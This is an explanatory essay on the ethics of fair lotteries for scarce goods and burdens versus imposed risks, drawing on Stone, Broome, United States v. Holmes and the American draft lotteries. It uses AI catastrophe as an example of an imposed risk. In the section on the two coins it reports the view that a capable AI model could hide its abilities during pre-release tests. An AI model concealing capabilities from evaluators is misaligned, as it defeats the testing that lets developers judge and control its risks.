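# Fair lotteries for unavoidable burdens, and lotteries created by choosing to take a risk

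## What is a fair lottery, and what is an imposed risk?

People have long drawn lots to settle who gets something scarce or who has to do something nobody wants to do. Greek cities filled many of their offices by lot, states have raised armies with draft lotteries, and a hospital with one kidney and two equally needy patients might toss a coin. Philosophers and political theorists call such a draw a fair lottery when the people in it have equally good cases and get equal chances. Much more often, people leave one another's fate to chance by doing things that may hurt someone, such as driving through a town or vaccinating a population with a vaccine that harms a few. Writers on the subject call this imposing a risk. Both practices produce losers, and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann discusses them together in *Good Reasons for Losers* because the losers of either can ask why they should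 accept the result.

Two invented cases show the two practices at their most similar. In the first, ten people are in a lifeboat that can carry nine, and unless somebody gets out, all ten will drown within the hour. Nobody volunteers, and nobody can think of a reason to choose one person over another, so they draw straws. The woman who draws the short straw goes into the water, and the other nine reach land.

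In the other case, the same ten people are eating supper in a house ashore, safe and well. In the workshop next door, a stranger is about to start a machine he has built. He bears them no ill will, and he hopes the machine will make something useful, some of which they may receive. He switches it on knowing there is a one in ten chance that it will explode and kill everyone in the house.

Each of the ten had a one in ten chance of dying in the boat, and each has the same chance of dying at supper. The stranger gave everyone equal odds and favoured nobody, but that alone doesn't settle whether his act is fair in the way the draw was, because the two cases differ in several other ways. A death was unavoidable only in the boat. The people there ran their own draw, while the stranger consulted no one. The straws pick out one person, while the machine kills all ten or none. The man with the straws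 was also trying to choose between people, and the stranger is not. Anyone who wants to defend or condemn the stranger has to say which of these differences matter and why.

People now ask this about artificial intelligence, because some of those who build the most advanced systems think the systems could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance at over 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Those are roughly the stranger's odds, and hardly anyone exposed to them has had a say. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas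 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people who would share the risk.

### The basic terms

A *burden* is a harm or duty that someone has to bear, such as a term of military service or, in the lifeboat, a death that lets nine others live. Most writing about lotteries concerns good things, but lots can allocate burdens just as well. Philosophy Talk's *The Luck of the Draw* (2008), a blog post for a radio programme on the subject, discusses the military draft alongside lotteries for housing and school places. Often the same situation can be described either way, as the lifeboat can be described as nine seats for ten people or as one death among ten people.

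A *claim* is a reason, owed to a particular person, for giving that person a good or sparing them a burden. A woman whose kidneys have failed has a claim to the spare kidney. If her surgeon also wants to practise a new technique on her, that is another reason to operate, but it isn't owed to her. Claims can be stronger or weaker, and whether a lottery is fair depends largely on whether the claims are equal. The same blog post gives the example of a state that sets each citizen's tax rate by lot. Even if the draw were perfectly random, the result would look absurdly unjust, because the lottery ignores differences in how much people can afford to pay.

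A thing is *indivisible* when nobody can split it among the people who have claims to it, or when splitting would ruin it. A kidney, unlike a cake, is indivisible. Spiekermann also counts goods that people could physically divide, but only with side effects so bad that they ought not to. The second condition he takes from earlier writers is scarcity, which means there are more claims than units of the good. The boat meets both conditions, since ten people have claims to nine places and one person's drowning cannot be divided among them.

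A *fair lottery* is a deliberate random choice that gives each person with an equal claim the same chance, as the straws do. The political theorist Peter Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, starts from the common intuition that such a draw is the right way to allocate a scarce good among people with equally strong claims to it. The social theorist Jon Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, follows a 1619 treatise on lots by the English clergyman Thomas Gataker in describing a lottery as an intentional choice to let something unintentional decide. Someone has to decide to draw lots and to choose which result will go with which person. Not every lottery gives equal chances. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, an ordinary citizen had one chance, while orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families had two.

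Giving people equal chances is harder than it sounds. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Elster quotes a calculation that pure chance would do this less than once in 10<sup>41</sup> attempts. Poor mixing explains a similar failure in the draft lottery of 1970. The look of a result doesn't show whether a lottery was fair, either. Elster imagines a class of twenty pupils in which only ten can receive some good. A teacher who goes through the names alphabetically with a jumbled list of yeses and noes may have picked that order to suit a favourite. If an unbiased machine happens to say yes to every other name, pupils who trust the machine have nothing to complain of, however regular the pattern looks.

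In ordinary speech, *risk* means a situation in which something bad may or may not happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes. Engineers and risk analysts more often mean the probability of the bad event multiplied by how bad it is, so a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths counts as the same risk as one certain death. A *created risk* is a chance of harm that exists only because someone chose to do something they didn't have to do. The encyclopedia's example is a person who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below.

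A created risk becomes an imposed one when it falls on people who did not choose it. A climber who goes up a cliff alone creates a risk but imposes it on nobody, except perhaps a rescue team. The brick thrower imposes a risk on every passer-by. According to the encyclopedia, it is not obvious that a probability calculation can express the moral difference between him and someone who aims a brick at a person's head. At least two further distinctions are needed, between intentional and unintentional exposure, and between risks people accept and risks they do not.

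Spiekermann adds that lotteries and imposed risks differ in why chance is involved. In a lottery, somebody introduces chance on purpose, to be fair to the people with claims. When a government vaccinates a million children with a vaccine that will harm a few of them, nobody wants the randomness; it comes with a policy that people want for other reasons. The stranger's machine is of this second kind, since he would much prefer one that never exploded.

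The machine also exposes the ten to a *common-fate risk*, in which everyone exposed comes to harm together or nobody does, as with passengers in a single aeroplane. On the boat, exactly one person dies whatever happens. In a third pattern, each of the ten runs a separate one-in-ten risk, say from swallowing a pill, and anywhere from none to ten could die. Each person's chance of dying is the same in all three patterns, yet people do not treat the patterns as interchangeable. *Equity and Public Risk* compared people's attitudes to the certain loss of one unidentified life and to separate risks with the same average number of deaths, spread over the same population. Most of the people it studied showed "catastrophe aversion", favouring the certain single death because it rules out a larger toll.

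Judging any of these cases requires a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened to the people involved without the action. In the boat, if nobody draws lots and nobody gets out, all ten people drown. In the house, all ten finish their supper unharmed. Invented cases have clear baselines because their inventor can stipulate them. If another workshop down the road had been about to start the same machine that evening, it would be much less clear what would have happened to the stranger's neighbours without him.

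Finally, one can judge an action *ex ante*, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by how they actually fare. Ex ante, the woman who drew the short straw had the same nine-in-ten chance of living as everybody else in the boat, but ex post she is dead and they are alive. An action can also be bad ex ante and turn out well ex post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the load gets across. Someone who judges only by what happened has to call that a good decision, and few people would. If the stranger's machine runs quietly all evening, the ten at supper will have lost nothing ex post, and may never learn that they faced a one-in-ten risk.

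### A coin in the air and a coin under a cup

The phrase "one chance in ten" can describe an outcome that is still undecided or one that is already settled but unknown. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half. If she tosses it and covers it with a cup before anyone can look, she is still right, given what she knows, to say that the probability is one half, even though the coin has already landed heads or tails.

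Spiekermann, who gives this example, says that the covered coin's *epistemic* probability of being heads is one half, meaning the probability given the evidence someone has. He defines *objective chance* as the probability given the widest evidence that is or could be available. The covered coin's objective chance of being heads is therefore either 0 or 1, since anyone can lift the cup and look. For the coin about to be tossed, experts could measure the coin, the throw and the floor as closely as they liked and would still put the probability of heads at one half.

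Physics may already have fixed how the coin will land. If so, a being that knew the position and speed of every particle could predict each toss, and the result of the coin in the air would be as settled as that of the coin under the cup. Some philosophers accept this. The metaphysician David Lewis held that real chance cannot exist in a fully determined world, so in such a world every lottery would depend on people's ignorance of the result. Spiekermann tries to avoid the problem by defining chance in terms of what human beings could find out. When a coin is thrown high with a strong spin and bounces before it settles, the result depends on details too fine for any instrument ever to capture. He thinks that is enough to call the toss chancy, even if physics has fixed the result. This is a reasonable way to mark the practical difference between the two coins, though a convinced determinist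 may reply that it only marks a deeper kind of ignorance.

People have long used their own ignorance as a lottery. In Gataker's treatise, two travellers who cannot agree on a road let the flight of the next bird decide. Something causes the bird to turn left or right, but the travellers neither know nor control it, so they can treat the two turns as equally likely. Elster thinks this may be enough for people to see the result as fair, provided the ignorance is genuine and shared. But one party may rig the event. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at an agreed spot, and Darius had arranged for his horse to be there earlier with a mare. Elster suggests two safeguards. The parties can use a past event, which nobody can now influence, and one party can name the event while the other decides what each result will mean. Spiekermann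 argues that even when the odds are equal and nobody can cheat, a draw that is still undecided when people rely on it is better than one that was decided long ago.

Drawing straws in the boat is partly settled and partly open. Once the man has closed his fist, the short straw is in place, but nobody has chosen it yet. The stranger's machine could be either. The danger may come from a spark that might or might not jump once the motor is running, so the outcome is open until then. Or one in ten of the castings he uses may have a hidden crack, and a cracked one always bursts. In that case, whether the machine will kill the ten people at supper is settled before he touches the switch, and "one in ten" only describes what he doesn't know. He would quote the same odds either way, but he could have checked the casting for a crack first.

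The danger from AI is less like drawing straws than either version of the machine is, because its probability is less well known. Dice and coins are almost the only things whose probabilities people know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts experts' expected failure rates for a new technology among the more uncertain probabilities, in need of continual revision. Häggström says nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for the release of a new AI model. Training may already have settled some of what such a model would do in a situation it has not yet met, just as the crack was already in the casting, and developers run tests before release to try to find out. Häggström thinks those tests cannot do this, partly because a capable enough model could hide its abilities during them.

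## Why is a lottery fair when people have equal claims and only some can be spared?

*On Fair Lotteries* (Stone 2008) recounts that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on a paper they sent to *Nature*, which related the structure of DNA to the way cells make proteins. Presumably neither man had a reason for putting himself first that the other couldn't match. The ten people in the lifeboat also have equal claims, but they have much more to lose. Most people feel that tossing a coin or drawing straws is the right way to settle such cases. Philosophers disagree about why, and some doubt that anyone is obliged to use a lottery.

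### Stone's argument for drawing lots

Stone gives his fullest answer in his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). According to a review on the blog Equality by Lot (2011), he defines a lottery as a process with several possible outcomes, where nobody can predict from the available information which one will occur. This unpredictability prevents anyone from steering the outcome. A man who chooses which passenger goes overboard may choose the one he dislikes, perhaps without admitting it to himself, but drawing straws gives that passenger the same chance as everyone else. A lottery keeps both good and bad reasons out of a choice, which Stone calls the *sanitizing effect*.

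This leads directly to Stone's *lottery principle*, that people should draw lots only when, and only as far as, they need to stop reasons from influencing a choice. In a review of the book, Adrian Vermeule (2012) of Harvard University identifies two kinds of case that Stone has in mind. In the first, the reasons have run out and a lottery breaks the tie. In the second, good reasons remain but bad ones are likely to influence the choice, as when Athens filled its offices by lot to keep out corruption and partisanship. A lottery then has a drawback, because it excludes merit along with bribery, and Stone thinks nobody can say in general whether the benefit outweighs it. He aims to explain every proper use of lots this way. *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone, 2010) argues that the appeals to indeterminacy, fairness and good incentives all reduce to the sanitizing effect.

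In the comments under Equality by Lot's *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), Stone replied that there is nothing contradictory in having a reason to ignore reasons. If one person must leave a boat and everyone is equally entitled to stay, the people in it have an excellent reason to draw straws, but that reason doesn't identify who should go. Stone also contrasted lots with intuition. Someone who follows a hunch can't say why she chose as she did, but a reason may have guided her. No reason, conscious or not, guides the result of a coin toss.

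The lottery principle covers only when drawing lots makes sense. Stone's *just lottery rule* is stronger because it requires anyone who must allocate a good under certain conditions to use a fair lottery. One condition is indeterminacy, meaning that the relevant reasons leave the matter open. In an interview with Philosophy Talk, Stone explained that people should first apply every relevant distinction and draw lots only if they still have no answer. For conscription, whether a young man is able-bodied is relevant, but his skin colour is not.

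The good must also be scarce and indivisible, or "lumpy", as Stone calls it. For example, if a hundred and one people want a hundred cinema tickets, tearing up tickets to make more shares would leave them worthless. Stone adds that the units must be alike, as the nine places in the boat are, at least if no seat is much safer than the rest.

Finally, the claims must be equally strong, and that can depend on what they are claims to. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses an old patient and a young one who need the same treatment. If each has a claim to medical care, their claims may well be equal. If each has a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger. If the ten people in the lifeboat included a boy of fifteen and a man of eighty, they would have to decide what their claims were to before they cut the straws.

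The rule rests on three tests of a just allocation. *Equality* means treating like cases alike. *Priority* means satisfying stronger claims first when not all can be satisfied. *Efficiency* means giving someone a benefit whenever this takes nothing from anybody else. In the boat, efficiency rules out letting all ten drown, since nine could live and the tenth would be no worse off. Priority doesn't help to choose the tenth, because no claim is stronger than the others. Equality is the difficult test, because no result in which nine live and one dies treats all ten alike. The equality has to lie in how the chooser treats them. Stone (2009) therefore lists fairness of treatment as a condition separate from the efficiency and fairness of outcomes, and says it shows only in the allocator's intentions. If the man with the straws had pushed the same woman overboard out of spite, the same nine people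 would have survived, but he would not have treated all ten equally.

Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends a council in Brighton and Hove, England, that caused an outcry by allocating school places by lot. He compares lotteries with two other ways to choose among people with equal claims, selection and auction. He argues that if people are selected by a relevant feature, their claims weren't equal, and that selecting by an irrelevant one is favouritism. He finds auctions more defensible because the winner's bid can go to the loser as compensation, and he would accept one between two people who find a casket on a beach. But when people have unequal wealth, an auction for something like an organ lets the rich buy longer lives.

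### Being spared as the scarce good

Stone states his rule for goods, but it can be adapted to a burden such as drowning. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone show how in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, in a passage written mainly by Stone. The citizens of classical Athens thought of public office as a good to which they all had equal claims, while modern citizens go to great lengths to avoid jury duty. They argue that if office is really a burden, *avoiding* it can be treated as the good to which everyone has an equal claim, and that a lottery is fair either way. In the lifeboat, that good is one of the nine places on board.

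Neither the just lottery rule nor this passage on burdens includes a condition that the burden be unavoidable, but Stone presupposes it, since his rule applies to an agent who "must allocate" something scarce. The joint report's discussion of political participation starts from "a fixed number of offices" and treats an increase in that number as a further choice that a state might make alongside the lottery. The *first-order decision* is whether there will be a burden and how large it will be. The *second-order decision* is who bears the burden once its size is settled. The just lottery rule covers only the second-order decision, so a court that needs twelve jurors can follow it exactly even if no one has asked whether the trial should take place.

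Stone's efficiency test comes closest to supplying the missing condition. If a lifeboat has room for all ten passengers, but the captain has them draw straws and throws the loser overboard, Stone can condemn the result as inefficient because the loser could have stayed without making anyone worse off. But this works only if nobody gains from the death. If the captain wants the space for a merchant's luggage, sparing the loser would make the merchant worse off, and the draw no longer fails the efficiency test. Stone would have to fall back on priority and rank a passenger's claim to life above a merchant's claim to luggage space. That is easy in this case, but much harder when exposing people to danger produces a medicine or a machine that might save other lives.

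Spiekermann finds wide agreement on when lotteries apply. Two of his conditions, practical indivisibility and scarcity, match Stone's. He adds the *primacy of fairness*, which requires that the reasons for respecting people's claims by lottery outweigh the reasons for allocating the good in any other way. Without this condition, somebody could always object that the good should go where it would help most. If only one of the ten can navigate, and the rest will probably die at sea without her, saving lives may matter more than giving everyone the same one-in-ten chance of drowning.

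None of these conditions concerns how the shortage arose. Scarcity only means that there are more claims than units. A hospital with one kidney for two patients meets the condition whether donors are few or the hospital had two kidneys and carelessly threw one away. The primacy of fairness doesn't address the shortage's origin either, since it compares a lottery with other ways of allocating the same good, not with making sure that there is enough for everyone.

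### What a chance is worth to the person who loses

The philosopher John Broome explains why lotteries are fair without relying on the sanitizing effect. As Piller reconstructs his theory, fairness means treating equal claims equally, and it is purely comparative. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, though a terrible waste. Giving it to one of them outright would be unfair to the other. A lottery is second best because one patient still goes without, but both get the same chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claims. When claims differ in strength, on his view, people's chances can be proportional to the strength of their claims.

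Broome doesn't need to add that the burden must be unavoidable, because his theory already implies that a needless draw is wrong. He holds that people's claims should be satisfied as well as treated equally. In the boat with room for ten, keeping everybody aboard does both, while drawing straws does neither fully. A lottery is appropriate only when it is impossible to spare everyone and too wasteful to spare no one. Even then, people may dislike it. Piller imagines children who want different outings on a Sunday and would rather stay at home than watch a sibling win the draw. He says that on Broome's theory they have a point about fairness, even if their parents overrule them.

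Scholars disagree about whether a chance can satisfy a claim at all. Stone, taking up a line from the philosopher David Wasserman, writes, "One cannot, after all, eat chances." Vermeule replies that people trade chances on markets and can buy food with the money, so chances are goods in both the ordinary and the economic sense.

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, attacks the idea more thoroughly. He imagines that you and another person both need rescuing and that the rescuer can save only one. She could toss a fair coin, or she could save the person whose name she wrote down earlier, which for all you know is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. If you care only about being saved, you have no reason to pay anything for the coin toss, because your prospects are the same either way. Treating the chance as a benefit in addition to those prospects would count it twice.

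Henning reaches the same conclusion by considering the loser. If you lost the coin toss and the authorities then declared it invalid and offered a new one with worse odds, you would accept at once. It would be strange to protest that they had robbed you of the fifty per cent chance you thought you'd had. He also compares chances to can openers. If several hungry people are to receive can openers before one of them gets the only can of food, each should want an opener. It doesn't follow that giving everyone an opener first is better for them than handing over one opener with the can. Similarly, a good chance is worth having if there is to be a lottery, but that doesn't make it better for people to have a lottery. Vermeule's point about markets therefore holds only in part. People do pay for chances, but they pay for the prospect of the prize, which the slip of paper also offers. Spiekermann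 would still prefer the coin, because its loser could easily have won.

### Respect and consent

Wasserman's own explanation is that by drawing lots, the person in charge shows the claimants that she takes their claims equally seriously and favours none of them. This accounts for why people resent it when someone who could have tossed a coin just picks the winner, even if the winner was as good a choice as any. It is less clear that she has a duty to toss the coin, since she might convey the same respect by explaining herself honestly. Wasserman's view doesn't require the burden to be unavoidable, but without that condition it gives strange results. When the captain of the half-empty boat draws straws, he shows that he regards his passengers as one another's equals, but he also shows disrespect for them all by being willing to drown any of them for nothing.

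Others think a lottery is fair because it is the one procedure that everyone involved has sufficient reason to accept. Vermeule similarly suggests that people who disagree about whether need or merit should count may all settle on a lottery as their second choice. It is surprisingly hard to justify lotteries using the best-known theories of hypothetical agreement. The economist John Harsanyi asks which policy people would choose if they had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in society. Stone points out that such choosers wouldn't need a lottery. If a black child and a white child want the same school place, a rule of always admitting the white child gives each chooser an even chance of the place, just as a coin toss would. Saunders answers that the equal chance of being either child is a fiction, because real children already have their skin colour.

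John Rawls gives his imaginary choosers no probabilities and has them pick the policy whose worst result is least bad. Stone objects that the worst result is the same with or without a lottery, since somebody goes without. Saunders replies that the loser of a lottery at least had a chance, and that a chance is itself a benefit. The appeal to agreement then depends on the claim that a chance is a benefit, which Henning rejects. Henning also rejects the consent view, and his slip of paper example raises a problem for it. If your prospects are the same with the slip as with the coin, it is hard to see what reason you have to consent to one and refuse the other.

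Agreement also depends on the other options. If one option spares everybody, Rawls's choosers will take it, because then nobody suffers the worst result. Harsanyi's choosers maximise their average prospects, so they could agree to an avoidable burden if it brought large enough gains.

Henning considers three defences of a duty to draw lots, based on surrogate satisfaction, procedural fairness and consent, and concludes that none succeeds. He sees no convincing reason to think that a rescuer who picks one of two equal claimants on a whim has done wrong. He doesn't object to lotteries themselves, which are practical and may spare the rescuer some anguish. Delannoi and his co-authors would call these "weak" uses of a lottery, because they don't depend on the fact that a lottery chooses without reasons. Henning worries that people who believe in the duty will tend to punish those who choose in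 some other way, which he thinks is unjustified.

### Impartial motives and rare ties

Stone's own account also has a weak point in the weight it puts on intentions. An allocator can intend to be impartial and still give people unequal odds. The officials who ran the American draft lottery of 1940 presumably meant to favour nobody, but the numbers they drew were far too uneven to have come from a well-mixed bowl. If the men had a complaint, good intentions were not enough to make the lottery just.

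A lottery may be fair even if the person holding it is not impartial. Spiekermann describes an allocator who can give a good directly to one claimant, Y, or hold a lottery between Y and Z, but cannot give it directly to Z. She is partial to Z and holds the lottery because it is the best she can do for him. Spiekermann argues that a lottery cannot remove the bias from the decision to hold it. Yet Y seems to have little to complain about, since an impartial person would have held the same lottery.

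Stone has replies to both cases. In 1940 nobody knew which numbers the poor mixing favoured, so nobody could exploit it. Saunders thinks that is enough for fairness, and that even a biased coin is fair if the caller doesn't know which side it favours. The partial allocator's preference led her to toss the coin but had no influence on how it landed. These replies are reasonable, but they make fairness depend on the procedure and on what people could have known about it, and hardly at all on what anyone intended. This change probably improves Stone's theory, since the sanitizing effect was always a property of procedures.

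Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, grants that lots can break ties but thinks patients' claims are almost never exactly equal. He was writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals in several countries had more patients than intensive care beds and many proposals for allocating the beds included some randomization. He argues that patients differ in how badly they need a bed and how much it would help them, and that even if two claims were equal, the slightest change in either would end the tie. He therefore wants doctors to treat the patients with the strongest claims, without a lottery. He thinks this is compatible with everyone's life being equally valuable, because people with equally valuable lives can have unequal claims to a particular ventilator.

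He is also unpersuaded by the argument that lots save time. Doctors can usually find out something about medical need even in an emergency. A lottery that weights people's chances by their claims may take longer, because somebody must first work out how much stronger one claim is than another. A lottery also doesn't relieve doctors of responsibility, because they still have to answer for the decision to hold it.

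Defenders of lotteries reply that claims need not be exactly equal. After a point doctors cannot reliably tell whose claim is stronger, and Stone holds that lots should be used once reasons have settled as much as they should. Fumagalli objects that Stone hasn't said how much that is. The criticism is fair, and it is stronger for hospitals than for the lifeboat. A patient's prognosis bears on her claim to a bed, whereas most of the differences between ten healthy people in a boat, such as who can row, are reasons to keep somebody aboard but don't strengthen that person's own claim to stay. Fumagalli also doubts that a random draw is the only justified way to break a real tie, an objection that would apply in the boat as well.

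Vredenburgh (2025), by contrast, argues in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* for lotteries even where claims are not tied. She criticizes the thresholds that turn an algorithm's predictions into decisions. For example, a bank might lend to everyone who scores 620 or more, although nobody could explain why 620 is a better cut-off than 615. Vredenburgh uses Broome's theory to argue that such thresholds are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer, especially where the criterion is both arbitrary and highly standardized. The standardized case supports her view well, because if every bank adopts the same cut-off, an applicant who scores 619 is refused everywhere, every time, for a difference that may mean nothing, whereas one bank's whim would disappoint that applicant only once. She also defends lotteries against the charge that they are morally no better than other arbitrary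 ways of choosing, which is close to Henning's complaint.

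## When is a burden unavoidable?

Stone's rule applies whenever something is scarce, even if the scarcity was avoidable. Two American legal scholars, Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examined the shortage itself in *Tragic Choices* (1978), a book about how societies share out goods such as artificial kidneys when some of the people who go without will die. They introduced the distinction between first-order decisions, such as how many artificial kidneys to make, and second-order decisions, such as which patients get one. They stress that the first-order decision is usually a real choice. A rich country could make enough of almost any single life-saving good if its people gave up enough of other things.

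In the 1960s American hospitals had far fewer artificial kidneys than patients who needed them, and a committee in Seattle chose who would get treatment, partly by judging their worth to society. *Tragic Random Choices*, a chapter on allocating goods by lot, recounts that people called it the "God committee" and that its members found the task so agonising that they handed it back to the doctors. Drawing names would have spared the committee this agony, but about as many people would have died. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for the treatment of nearly everyone with kidney failure, which removed most of the need to choose among patients.

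A lottery settles only the second-order decision about who gets treated, though holding one in public may influence the first-order decision about how much treatment to supply. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that a visible coin toss would draw attention to the shortage. Officials may not welcome that attention. A doctor who secretly picks a patient at random and then gives a medical reason hides the shortage. An auction would affect the supply more directly, because the hospital could spend the winning bid on equipment and perhaps treat both patients next time, but most people would hate to see a hospital sell treatment to the highest bidder.

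In an early review of *Tragic Choices* (1978), Kirkus Reviews objects that Calabresi never asks whether a society should reject some technologies because they create new shortages. Nobody could be refused an artificial kidney, for example, before one existed. The objection is weak against artificial kidneys, since patients who don't get one are no worse off than they would have been before the invention. It would be stronger against an invention that endangered people who had been safe.

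Whether a shortage is fixed also depends on who is deciding, and when. Perry and Zarsky, in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era* (2022), note that studies of rationing during the pandemic took the shortage of ventilators, beds and staff as given. They quote the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues, who called limits on treatment "a necessary response to the overwhelming effects of a pandemic". That is true for a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. But New York's health department had issued guidelines for rationing ventilators in 2015, when the state still had years to buy more. Buying enough for a pandemic that might never come would have been expensive, and the state may have had better uses for the money, but not buying them was still a first-order decision. Perry and Zarsky's argument that hospitals should often use queues instead of lotteries concerns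 only the second-order decision.

### The longboat of the *William Brown*

In 1842 an American court had to deal with both decisions in a real lifeboat case. The *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia with 17 crew and 65 passengers, struck an iceberg about 250 miles from land on the night of 19 April 1841. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the captain, all the crew and about half the passengers escaped in the ship's two boats. The boats had no room for the other 31 passengers, who went down with the ship.

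The captain's small boat held ten people, and the longboat, which leaked, held 41. Before the boats separated the next morning, the first mate, Francis Rhodes, told the captain that he would have to throw some people out. "Let it be the last resort," the captain replied. That night, in heavy rain and rough water, with icebergs in view, Rhodes gave the order, and the sailors threw out fourteen men and two women. They spared the married men and threw out no crew members. According to *Alexander Holmes Trial*, the two women were sisters of a man already thrown out and had demanded to go with him. A passing ship rescued everyone left in the longboat the following morning.

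Prosecutors charged a sailor named Alexander Holmes, the only one of the crew they could find in Philadelphia, with manslaughter. They argued that the sailors had no right to kill without notice, consultation or lots unless the danger left no time to deliberate, and that sailors are paid to face danger on the passengers' behalf. According to the report of *United States v. Holmes*, his lawyers asked who had ever heard of casting lots at midnight in a sinking boat. They said the sailors' way of choosing was more humane than lots because it kept husbands and wives together. They also argued that the desperate situation had returned everyone aboard to a state of nature, in which a sailor owed a passenger no more than the passenger owed him.

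Justice Henry Baldwin rejected the last argument, and his instructions to the jury began with the first-order decision. He told them that nobody could plead necessity unless people had exhausted all ordinary means of saving themselves and the danger was so immediate and overwhelming that each had to take a life or lose his own. If an accident that neither caused leaves two strangers where only one can survive, he said, either may save himself at the other's expense. A sailor may not do this to a passenger, because the sailor has taken on the dangers of the voyage. The boat has to keep the captain and enough sailors to handle it, or everyone will die, but any other sailors may not save themselves by sacrificing passengers. Two sailors may struggle over a plank that will hold only one of them, but a sailor may not take the plank from a passenger.

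Baldwin turned to drawing lots only after this. If people can see the disaster coming and have time, they should consult one another and agree on a method that gives those "in equal relations" an equal chance. He knew of no statute or precedent that specified the method, but writers agreed on drawing lots in the similar case of a starving crew that has to eat one of its members. Baldwin could think of "no mode so consonant both to humanity and to justice". If the person chosen resisted, the others could use force. People could skip the draw only if they had no time for it, and a sudden final crisis was no excuse if they had seen it coming and could have drawn lots earlier. This weakened Holmes's defence, since Rhodes and the captain had discussed the matter that morning.

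The jury deliberated for about sixteen hours, came back once unable to agree, and then convicted Holmes but recommended mercy. Baldwin could have imprisoned him for three years and fined him $1,000, but sentenced him to six months in solitary confinement at hard labour and a fine of $20. President John Tyler refused a pardon because the court would not join in asking for one, though the authorities later remitted the penalty.

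A fair draw among all 41 people would not have satisfied Baldwin. If the boat could have stayed afloat with everyone in it, each death was unlawful however the sailors chose the victims. If some people did have to go, the surplus sailors should not have been in the same draw as the passengers. Baldwin also refused to let the sailors judge whether they had to kill. Holmes's sincere belief that he had to was not enough, and he had to satisfy the jury. One of Baldwin's reasons was that if the sailors' opinion entitled them to throw out passengers, the passengers' opinion would entitle them to throw out sailors, whom they might outnumber ten to one.

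The boat survived the night with 25 people in it, but nobody knows whether it would have survived with 41, so it is hard to say even in hindsight whether the deaths were necessary. Suppose that lightening the boat made rescue certain for those who remained. If the full boat had a probability *p* of lasting until the ship arrived, keeping everyone aboard would have saved 41*p* people on average, which is more than 25 only if *p* is above 25/41, or about 61%. If all 41 had drawn lots, each would also have had about a 61% chance of staying in the boat, so anyone who thought the full boat was less likely than that to last had a selfish reason to agree to a draw.

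Baldwin's test is stricter than this. If the full boat had had a 40% chance of surviving, a draw would have improved everyone's odds, but the sailors could hardly have said that death was the only alternative. The defence thought it monstrous to calculate such odds in a courtroom a year later, when Holmes had had to guess in the dark. That is a good reason for a light sentence, but less clearly a reason to let sailors act on their guesses, because the passengers bore the consequences of a mistake.

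There had also been an earlier and much easier opportunity to avoid the burden. The ship's two boats could not hold the 82 people aboard, and whoever fitted her out could have added another before she left Liverpool. By the time the longboat was leaking among the icebergs, the shortage of boats was beyond anyone's control.

### Two complaints about the draft

Americans who called the draft lotteries unfair could have meant that officials had mixed the lots badly, or that the country should not have been drafting men for that war at all.

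There is strong evidence that the capsules in the 1940 lottery were badly mixed. Officials emptied them into a glass bowl in batches of about a hundred, roughly in numerical order, and stirred them with a small paddle. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, cites witnesses who said the paddle couldn't reach deep enough. Numbers from the same batch therefore stayed together, which explains why none between 300 and 600 came up for so long.

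The next such failure came on 1 December 1969, when officials drew the 366 possible birthdays to set the order in which men would be called up in 1970. They had put January's capsules in a box, pushed February's into them with a cardboard divider, and carried on this way through the year, so January's capsules were mixed eleven times and December's only once. Nobody stirred the capsules after pouring them into the bowl, and the people who drew them mostly took them from the top.

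A well-mixed bowl would have given every month an average draft number of about 183.5, with some random variation. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) lists the real averages, which fell unevenly from 201.2 for January to 121.5 for December. The army called men with low numbers first, and eventually called those with numbers up to 195 (LibreTexts, *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*).

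Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, offers a simple test. He splits the year into two halves of 183 days and the draft numbers into a low half and a high half. A fair draw should give each half of the year about 91.5 of the low numbers, but the first half got 74 and the second got 109. The high numbers are off by the same amount in the opposite direction, so all four counts differ from the expected count by 17.5. Statisticians measure the total discrepancy by squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count, and adding the results, which here gives 4 × 17.5²/91.5, or about 13.4. A fair draw would produce a figure that high less than once in 2,000 attempts.

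The problem could be fixed. Seventeen days after the draw, Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who passed his questions to the Princeton statistician John Tukey. Tukey and his colleagues recommended combining more than one random device. If two people distrust each other's coins, they can each toss one and see whether the two match. As long as one coin is fair, the chance of a match is fifty-fifty, even if the other coin has two heads. Tukey proposed matching each birthday at random with a number from 501 to 866, and then matching those numbers at random with the numbers from 1 to 366. Bad mixing at one stage would then do little harm if the other stage went well. The Selective Service took up the statisticians' ideas. Starr's test gives 0.46 for the lottery for 1971, a figure that a fair draw would exceed about half the time.

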